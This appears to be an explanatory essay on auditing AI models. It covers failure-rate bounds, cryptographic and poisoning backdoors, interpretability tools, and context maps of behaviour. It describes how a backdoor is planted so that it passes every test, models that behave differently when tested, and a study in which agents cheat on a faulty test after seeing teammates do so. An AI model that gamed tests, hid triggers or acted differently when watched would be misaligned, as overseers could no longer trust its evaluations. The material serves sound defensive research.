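Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit for small medical trials. In one example, a cancer drug permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none lose any hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. This is a weak conclusion, and Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless because of a few uneventful cases. Treating the limit as an estimate of the rate is also a mistake. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety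 evidence, notes that using $3/n$ to assign frequencies can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

If an AI model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it could still fail about 300,000 times in a billion decisions. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure, so some researchers try to estimate rare failures from a model's weights instead.

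Even the figure of 300,000 applies only if deployment resembles the tests. Suppose the payment agent's auditors always leave logging on. The agent then rejects every request from a stranger, urgent or not, and passes however many tests they run. If the company later turns logging off, the agent approves every urgent request from a stranger. The auditors' calculation was correct, but only for requests with logging on. A language model that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates the same problem.

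Fraudsters can also change the distribution. Urgent requests from strangers might be very rare at first, but anyone who learns that they work can send thousands.

### Two models that agree on every test

The extreme case is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants instructions for changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves the loan. The bank's tests on ordinary applications do not reveal the backdoor.

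Their simplest construction starts with any network $N$ that gives a yes-or-no answer. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and picks a secret string of $n$ random bits. A modified network, $N'$, counts the non-negative numbers in each group and records 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. If all $n$ results match the secret string, $N'$ takes its answer from the sign of one chosen input number. Otherwise it gives the same answer as $N$.

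An input chosen without knowledge of the secret has a $2^{-n}$ chance of matching it. With $n = 60$, the chance that a billion tests include a match is about one in a billion, so the two networks would almost certainly agree on every test. But someone who knows the secret can start from any input and create a match by flipping at most one sign per group, then choose the answer by flipping one more sign.

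An auditor who examined the structure of $N'$ could find the comparison and copy the secret. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the secret string with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The auditor might still notice the signature checker but, even with a full description of the network, has no efficient way to find an input that activates it.

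### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

To define "undetectable", Goldwasser and colleagues consider a detector $A$ that receives either an honestly trained model $h$ or a backdoored model $\tilde{h}$, and outputs 1 or 0 as its verdict. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector,

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]\right| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a key, and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for any fixed $k$. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of $n$.

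The broadest proof covers detectors that can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is undetectable to these detectors, whatever training procedure the client specifies.

The result for detectors that can see all the weights and the training data is narrower. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. It covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the training algorithm exactly and tampers only with its random numbers. After training, adding the secret key to an input reverses the model's answer.

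Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to a class of deep networks. Honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find different inputs that the network treats as almost identical, which is hard for anyone else under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem only covers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Developers normally train the first layer of a language model, so the theorem doesn't apply to language models as they are usually built.

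Some backdoors are easier to recover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a training procedure can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same procedure to learn to recognise it. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor is unlikely to have any.

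Unless the cryptographic assumptions are false, these results rule out an efficient inspection method that can tell whether a network is clean or backdoored for every network of the kinds covered. They don't imply that ordinary training produces hidden backdoors, or that auditors can't find the ones attackers plant in practice. The signature construction works on any model, including one with a goal and a planner, so auditors could correctly identify a harmless goal and still miss a mechanism that bypasses it.

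Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could defend against a backdoor without detecting it, by supplying the random numbers for training or by adding noise to each input to disrupt triggers. Noise helps only if it is larger than the changes the attacker makes to the input.

### Proving that nothing else matters

For simple systems, understanding the internal causes can replace testing entirely. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. You could confirm this by trying all 256 input combinations. You could also notice that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, and that the last gate outputs TRUE if either half does. Because the halves are opposites, one of them is always TRUE, so the output is too.

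Neural networks rarely have such a tidy structure. A proof has to allow for the worst that every interaction between parts of the network could do, including interactions that play no real role in the behaviour. ARC's example is a vision network in which one neuron detects curves and passes the information to a later one. To guarantee what the later neuron does, a proof would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere that cancels the signal. These allowances add up. Researchers proved lower limits on the accuracy of a small language-model-style network trained on a simple task, but the shorter proofs gave much weaker limits than checking every input.

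ARC considers such guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long term. It proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that no further structure matters until someone points it out. Similarly, we can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random. A heuristic explanation supports a completeness claim only provisionally, and a well-hidden backdoor is the kind of structure that the default assumption would miss.

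### Is a model without search harmless?

If claims about every input are out of reach, a developer might hope that a model without a planner can't do much damage anyway. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth raises this possibility in a parenthesis, without committing himself to it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI is seriously dangerous only if it can get its way despite obstacles it has never met, including people who try to stop it.
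2. Doing that requires retargetable search.
3. This model has no retargetable search.
4. Therefore, this model isn't seriously dangerous.

The best support for the second premise is Wentworth's (2022) argument in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that training favours compact solutions, and that one search routine reused on every subproblem is more compact than a separate method for each. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis adds that agents in the real world constantly face situations for which they can't have memorised a response, which creates direct pressure towards generality when failure is fatal. These are reasons to expect search in capable systems, but they don't show that capable systems need it.

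Habits can also contain the results of earlier search. *clarifying mesa optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster who has one second per move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics formed over years of comparing long sequences of moves, without making those comparisons during the game, and would still beat most opponents. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* makes a similar distinction between systems that evaluate options when they decide and systems that have learned to go straight from inputs to solutions.

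The first premise overlooks harm that meets no resistance. If the payment agent makes 300,000 bad approvals averaging $1,000 each, its owners lose $300 million, even though the agent never predicted or planned anything. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* describes a network that has learned only to move towards the nearest key. A system like this can stay competent in new surroundings and do things so harmful that its developers would rather it had stopped working. The essay adds that people are dangerous even though they mostly act without explicit optimisation. A commenter replied that the September 11 attackers must have searched for a plan.

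Another commenter used an example of three prisoners to defend a narrower version of the argument. Alice spends every free moment planning her escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never looks for one. Bob is much like Carol, but he spends an hour a day working on his escape. If the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable, Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail together, a probability of $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. But Alice and Bob will try to make all five fail at once.

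This is a good reason to think that sustained harm against active opposition needs planning. When a bank closes a loophole, an agent with fixed habits won't look for another. It is also a reason to worry about models that plan only occasionally, since Bob is almost as hard to contain as Alice. But Carol's odds depend on the layers failing independently, and five automated checks that are all less strict on urgent requests would tend to fail together. Even with independent layers, a billion attempts would produce about 10,000 failures. The planning can also happen outside the model, because a fraudster can probe the agent, learn its habits and adapt whenever the bank does.

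The limited claim that remains is that a model which can't plan, even in its written reasoning, is less likely to defeat safeguards it has never encountered. To rely on this claim, developers would have to show that the model contains no planner anywhere, which is itself a completeness claim.

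## Finding the internal features that drive a choice

Researchers have more tools for causal claims about single decisions than for the other kinds of safety claim. They look for decision-relevant features, usually in five steps:

1. Fix a decision and a contrast. "Why did the agent approve this invoice?" has no definite answer until someone says what to compare it with, such as the same invoice without the word "urgent". Researchers also choose a number that measures the decision, usually the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "reject".
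2. Choose the units that could be causes. They might be fields of the input, individual neurons, or features that a second model has learned to pick out of the activations.
3. Score every unit for its influence on the decision. A large model has millions of units, so this step often relies on a fast approximation.
4. Confirm the highest-scoring units by intervening on them.
5. Use the resulting explanation to predict decisions on inputs that played no part in the search.

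The explanation for a choice can change depending on which case we compare it to. When the payment agent approves an urgent request from a stranger with logging off, the urgency explains the approval if we compare it to a routine request, but the missing log explains it if we compare it to the same request with logging on.

### Ways to score a unit

Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If $L(x)$ is the measure of the decision on input $x$, and $\bar{n}$ is the replacement value for unit $n$, the unit's effect is

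$$L(x) - L(x \mid n \leftarrow \bar{n})$$

Setting a unit to zero can be a poor choice. Some units are never near zero in normal use, so zeroing them may make the rest of the network behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. Setting a unit to its average value is usually safer.

In activation patching, the replacement comes from a specific contrasting input $x'$. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, define the effect as an average over many pairs of inputs:

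$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,L(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')) - L(x)\,\right]$$

This measures the effect directly, but it takes a separate run of the model for each unit and each pair of inputs. A million units and 100 pairs would take 100 million runs.

Gradients are much cheaper. The gradient $\partial L / \partial n$ is the rate at which the decision measure changes when someone nudges the activation slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all units at once. Gradient attribution ranks units, or words of the input, by the size of their gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change that patching would have made:

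$$\hat{c}(n) = (n(x') - n(x)) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Gradients alone can rank the wrong feature first. For every request, the gradients in the payment agent's formula are 4 for a known supplier, 2 for urgency and −2 for logging, so they would rank the supplier first even when two requests from strangers differ only in urgency. Multiplying each gradient by the change in its feature correctly gives 0 for the supplier and −2 for urgency.

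Attribution patching is exact here because the agent's score is a linear function of its cues. Real networks are nonlinear, so a slope measured at one point can be badly wrong about the effect of a large change. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on sentences like "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". It failed for the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, where its results had a correlation of only 0.006 with those of real activation patching.

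Their alternative, relevance patching, replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = (n(x') - n(x)) \cdot \rho(n)$$

To calculate $\rho$, researchers start from the decision measure and work backwards, dividing the credit at each layer among the units that fed into it. They treat some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step. Where the network multiplies two signals, each gets half the credit. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching, but it raised the correlation in the GPT-2 Large test from 0.006 to 0.956. With a correlation that high, it is a good substitute for activation patching, though it will tend to miss whatever activation patching misses.

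### A hundred weak cues

Suppose a larger version of the payment agent uses 100 cues, such as a familiar layout, a round total or a polite greeting. Each cue that is present adds 0.05 to the log-odds of approval, $z$, and the agent approves with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

On one invoice, all 100 cues are present.

| Cues removed | Log-odds | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
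| 0 | 5.00 | 0.9933 |
| 1 | 4.95 | 0.9930 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 0.924 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing any one cue lowers the probability of approval by 0.03 percentage points. An auditor who tests the cues one at a time and ignores effects smaller than one point will report that none of them matters, even though together they are the only reason the agent is more likely to approve the invoice than to reject it.

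The individual effects add up to only 3.4 points, but removing all the cues together lowers the probability by 49. The curve is nearly flat when the probability is close to 1, so the first few removals barely change it. Attribution patching measures the slope at this same flat spot, so it estimates the effect of the whole group at only 3.3 points.

Log-odds are a better measure, because each cue's effect is 0.05 and the effects add up to exactly 5. This is one reason researchers prefer differences between scores to probabilities. But each cue contributes only 1% of the total, so a list of the ten most important cues would leave out 90% of the explanation.

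Backup cues cause a different problem, which changing the scale can't fix. For example, the agent might approve an invoice if it has either a purchase order number or a matching delivery note. When both are present, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both reverses the decision. An auditor could test cues in groups, but 100 cues form 4,950 pairs and about $10^{30}$ groups in all. Testing groups is practical only if the auditor already has some idea which cues can substitute for each other.

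In their study of arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues sorted the important neurons in Llama 3 8B by type of rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer lies in a certain range". When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems matching that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It didn't fall further partly because each problem also matches several other rules, whose neurons still push towards the right answer.

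They then identified every rule type that applied to a particular problem and switched off the best-matching neurons from those types together. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In another model, Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

A list of rules was still not enough to predict the model's mistakes. On average, the problems it got wrong matched more rules than the ones it got right, though the researchers had expected them to match fewer. But the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on those problems. Predicting what a collection of heuristics will do therefore requires knowing how strongly each one contributes, as well as which cues trigger it.

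### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Heuristics can also explain behaviour that looks like a single calculation. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" If $r$ is the numeral and $s$ is the size of the unit, the correct answer depends on the sign of

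$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the base-10 logarithms of the numerals differ by 1.96 and those of the units by −2. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The numerals and units point to opposite answers, and the models made most of their mistakes in close cases like this.

The researchers then fitted simple statistical models to predict how strongly a language model preferred one answer. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths, the exact total accounted for 69% of the variation, while two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, together accounted for 82%. In close cases, the exact total accounted for 2% and the crude cues for 76%.

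For the causal test, Sasaki and colleagues located one part of the activations that carried the difference in numerals and another that carried the difference in units. They replaced the numeral part with its value from a second prompt and the unit part with its value from a third, then checked whether the model's answer changed as expected. The answer did so more reliably than when they assumed other intermediate quantities, such as each length converted to a common scale.

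This is good evidence that the model uses the two differences, but not that it uses them crudely. The researchers computed the expected answer by adding the two differences and taking the sign, which is the correct rule, so a model that did the sum exactly would also pass the test. The case for heuristics therefore depends on the pattern of errors and on the statistical models, which can't represent complicated interactions between cues.

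Sasaki and colleagues caution that their methods don't uniquely identify the mechanism. The methods give a simpler description that matches the model's behaviour, but other mechanisms could match it too. The result may also not carry over to models that reason in writing, since the one they tried often converted the units explicitly.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has the same problem. Attribution, probing, learned features and even causal analyses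 can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

If researchers score 10,000 units and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 500 irrelevant units will pass, and a few of them will probably seem to support a plausible explanation. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and comparing it with explicit alternatives. Researchers can make such comparisons by running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network, or by testing how well the explanation predicts new decisions, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

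### Predicting decisions from ten examples

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help an auditor predict a model's decisions. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. The models decided whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violated a policy. Each input had ten named fields, such as a car's price and condition, but the rule depended on only one to four of them. Each rule was a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question.

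A third of the models learned to follow their answer with a faithful explanation of the rule. Another third learned to give a confident but misleading explanation that named only fields the rule didn't use. The rest weren't trained to give explanations.

The auditor was also an AI. GPT-5.1 received a model's answers to ten randomly chosen inputs, along with the output of at most one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. Besides gradients and relevance patching, the tools included:

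- the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer directly into scores for words, as if that layer were the last
- a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands
- circuit tracing, which maps how such features influence one another on the way from input to output

For comparison, the researchers also started the model's reply with its answer and the word "because" and let the model finish the sentence. The table gives the percentage of new decisions the auditor predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

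| Extra information | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanation was honest, asking the model was the best method. When it gave no explanation or a misleading one, the two gradient-based methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools did not reliably improve it.

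The auditor might have achieved part of the gain from gradients by reasoning better about the same ten answers. Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that never looked inside the model. It generated 200,000 possible decision trees, kept those consistent with the ten answers, and took a vote over their predictions. It was right 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of the time in the three conditions, about as often as the auditor with gradients, though it had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree. Relevance patching beat the program by 2.6 and 3.1 percentage points in the first two conditions, but by only 0.2 when explanations were misleading, the case that matters most for a model that may be hiding something.

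Relevance patching helped most with rules of moderate difficulty. When the model gave no explanation, relevance patching raised the auditor's accuracy by about 6 points for rules that used two or three fields. For rules that used only one, the auditor predicted 94% of decisions without any tool, so there was little room to improve. For rules that used four, relevance patching raised accuracy from 57% to 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. It was much better at showing which fields mattered than at showing thresholds, such as the price above which the model stops buying.

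The researchers then gave the problem to an AI research agent, Claude Code, which tried 78 variants of the auditor in about 25 hours. The best variant improved on relevance patching by one or two points and didn't use any fundamentally new source of information.

### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $D$ be the ten known answers, $V$ the model's own explanation, $X$ a new input, $Y$ the model's answer to it and $W$ the tool's output. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

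$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

$I$ is how much information the tool adds about the answer for someone who already has everything else. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question contains about 0.69 units of information. A tool that adds 0.005 units can improve accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.0025}$, or 5 percentage points.

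The proof is short. Someone who assigns probability $\eta$ to "yes" should guess the more likely answer, and will be right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + |\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. Seeing the tool's output changes $\eta$, and accuracy can't improve by more than the average size of this change. Pinsker's inequality then limits that average in terms of the information the output provides.

The theorem explains why the study had to control what the models said about themselves. If a model's explanation already reveals the rule, a tool can add nothing. Researchers who never ask the model could then credit the tool with finding something that a simple question would have revealed. However, the limit applies only to someone who uses the information perfectly. A real auditor could gain more than the limit allows from a tool that only makes known facts easier to use.

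### Representing a task and computing a decision

All of these tools read the same network, but most of them failed. Zhong and colleagues suggest they failed because they mostly detect how a model represents its task, while an auditor needs to know how it computes its decision. A model that reads a description of a car will represent the brand, price and condition, whether or not its decision rule uses them.

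To test this, the researchers used each tool to score the importance of every field in 80 of the car-buying models. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field it was, and how much more depended on whether the field was in the rule. The figures were 47% and 2% for the logit lens, 3% and 56% for relevance patching, and 5% and 19% for gradients.

One of the models answered yes for any used car. When it read a description of a used BMW, the sparse autoencoder's active features included some for the BMW brand and vehicle safety, which didn't affect the answer. A feature for the car's condition was also active, but the autoencoder's output didn't show that this was the one that mattered. Probes also don't show whether the information they detect affects the answer.

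The study was unusually favourable to gradients, because every possible cause was a labelled field in the input. It may also have put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage, because the ones it used came from the original Gemma model, before it learned any of the hidden rules, and so could not have learned features for those rules. The researchers tried mixing general text into the training to keep the models closer to the original, but this didn't help. Auditors of real models can't count on labelled fields, so they have to decide which internal units to examine.

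### Neurons or learned features

Neurons are the obvious choice, but for years many researchers thought they were unsuitable because a single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image network, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for these "polysemantic" neurons was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. If superposition is common, individual neurons reveal little, and researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts first.

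In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original examples of superposition. He retrained the image network that contained them, making ordinary improvements to its architecture but keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

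Cammarata thinks most of the remaining puzzling neurons grow outwards from one concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. He adds that the figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

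In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model. Its loss, the standard measure of error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, it is usually enough to check whether the passage mentions Colorado. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

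Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from neurons needed no more units than explanations built from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

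The strongest objection is the number of neurons involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Across 23 open models, larger models generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron has a clear description, no auditor can read 286,000 descriptions for each token. A small rise in average loss could also hide the removal of an important neuron, since a neuron that matters for one payment in a million has almost no effect on the average.

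Some evidence also supports using units other than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with principal components, the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in the activations. The components gave more complete explanations and were easier to interpret. But AlexNet is much older than the networks in which neurons now look clean, and according to Cammarata, the old architectures were part of the problem.

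Learned features can look informative without explaining an agent's choice. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small game-playing agent to sort shapes into four buckets according to one of two hidden rules, which it had to work out by trial and error. A sparse autoencoder found features that matched the shape and the bucket the agent chose. Whenever the agent chose a bucket, at least one feature matching that bucket was active, but when such a feature was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time. The researchers trained the autoencoder partly to predict the agent's actions, so it isn't surprising that its features reflect them. They didn't test whether changing a feature would change the agent's choice.

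The choice of inputs may matter as much as the choice of units. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) responds to Goodfire by pointing out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Researchers describe a neuron using the text they happened to examine, and the neuron's most important function may be one that this text never triggers.

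For auditing, the most useful evidence comes from testing the units on real problems. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also by Shone and Dunlap, reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Neurons also detected harmful text without any training, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So they are a reasonable place to start, especially when there are no labelled examples of the problem. But knowing what a unit represents isn't enough to tell whether it caused a decision. An easily interpreted neuron for "BMW" would have misled the auditor of the car-buying model just as easily as a learned feature.

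### Causes that the search missed

A successful intervention shows that changing a certain unit by a certain amount changed the decision on the inputs tested, but researchers may still have missed other causes. In Pando, when the hidden rule used four fields and the model gave no explanation, the auditor using relevance patching found only 46% of the fields in the rule, although 81% of the fields it named were correct.

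Researchers can estimate how much is missing by keeping only the units on their list and setting everything else to its average. The result is a faithfulness score, which Nikankin and colleagues define as

$$F = \frac{m(\text{list}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer when only the named units are working normally. A score of 1 means that the listed units account for all of this preference. The 96% that the arithmetic components retained is a score of this kind, and it leaves a small part of the behaviour to units nobody listed. The score is also an average over the prompts that researchers tried.

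A list of features can get a perfect faithfulness score and still omit an important one if no test input activates it. Suppose the agent with 100 cues also has a unit that adds 20 to the log-odds only when an invoice contains a particular reference number. If no test invoice contains that number, removing the unit has no effect on the results, and its gradient can be zero. A list of the 100 cues then gets a faithfulness score of exactly 1, but anyone who knows the number can get any invoice approved. To find the unit, auditors would need to test an invoice that activates it or use a method that doesn't need one.

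## Mapping how behaviour changes with context

Developers often give auditors access only to a model's outputs. Auditors can still map the model's dispositions by recording how often it shows a given behaviour in each kind of situation. The regression that predicted when the maze network would go to the cheese was a small map of this kind.

### Building a map

Auditors can build a map in six steps:

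1. List the factors that might affect the behaviour. For an agent that pays invoices, these could include the supplier, the urgency, the logging and what other agents have recently done.
2. Vary the factors jointly, for example by tossing a coin for each one in every test.
3. Run each context several times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can respond differently to the same input.
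4. Fit a predictor, such as a regression, that estimates the failure rate from the factors and their combinations.
5. Check the predictor on combinations that played no part in fitting it.
6. Search for the contexts with the highest failure rates and test those again.

The payment agent shows why auditors should vary the factors jointly. Suppose they start with a routine request from a stranger, with logging on, which scores −3. Either marking the request as urgent or turning logging off raises the score to −1, but the agent still rejects the request. Auditors who change one cue at a time see three rejections and no sign of danger. The agent approves the request only when both cues change, which raises the score to 1.

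The retest in the last step guards against mistaking chance failures for an effect of context. With ten yes-or-no factors, there are 1,024 contexts. If an agent fails 5% of the time in every context and the auditors run each one 20 times, two or three contexts will probably show five or more failures, an apparent rate of at least 25%. Fresh runs of those contexts would give an estimate of about 5%.

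### Failures that need ten conditions at once

Some failures might happen only when ten separate yes-or-no conditions all hold. A random context meets all ten with probability $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so the chance that 1,000 random tests miss the failure is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.38$$

Lowering the chance of missing the failure to 5% takes about 3,070 tests. Auditors who switch on each condition only by itself will never find the failure, however often they repeat the tests.

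With only ten factors, they could instead try all 1,024 contexts, which is certain to expose a failure that happens every time its conditions hold. If the failure happens in only one in ten of those attempts, they need 29 runs per context for a 95% chance of seeing it, or nearly 30,000 runs in total.

Combinations of a few conditions are much easier to cover. Forty factors form 9,880 groups of three, and each group has eight possible settings, which makes 79,040 combinations. Each random test includes any particular combination with probability 1/8. The expected number of combinations that 100 random tests miss is

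$$79{,}040 \times \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{100} \approx 0.13$$

so 100 tests will probably include them all. Random joint variation therefore works well if behaviour depends on only a few factors at a time. Auditors can't be sure that it does, or that the factors that matter are on their list.

### Agents that see a teammate cheat

Failure rates can change greatly while the model and the task stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, each a separate session with one of six commercial models. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by making the faulty test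 pass.

In most of the experiments, some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. These results are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and come from several experiments with slightly different instructions.

| Context | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| The record shows only honest work | 4% |
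| The record shows a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of record, plus a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

An auditor might call this model fairly honest after testing it alone, but would call it a cheat after testing it in a team where another member cheated successfully. Neither description predicts its behaviour in the other setting.

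The factors also interact. When the record had no labels, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the teammate's cheat was unlabelled, but 82% cheated after the same warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted. A researcher who tested warnings only with unlabelled records would greatly overestimate how well they work.

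Agents copied cheats in 48 of 84 cases when other agents had written them, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. Auditors who write their test examples by hand could therefore underestimate a risk.

Another experiment placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If the agents were independent, the $3/n$ bound would put the failure rate on the second problem below about 1 in 1,000, but agents in a network aren't independent. A bigger weakness is that these agents all worked on the same problem, so their results are evidence about that problem only.

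The results also depend on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Other Anthropic models may behave differently. Vaid mentions another group's experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

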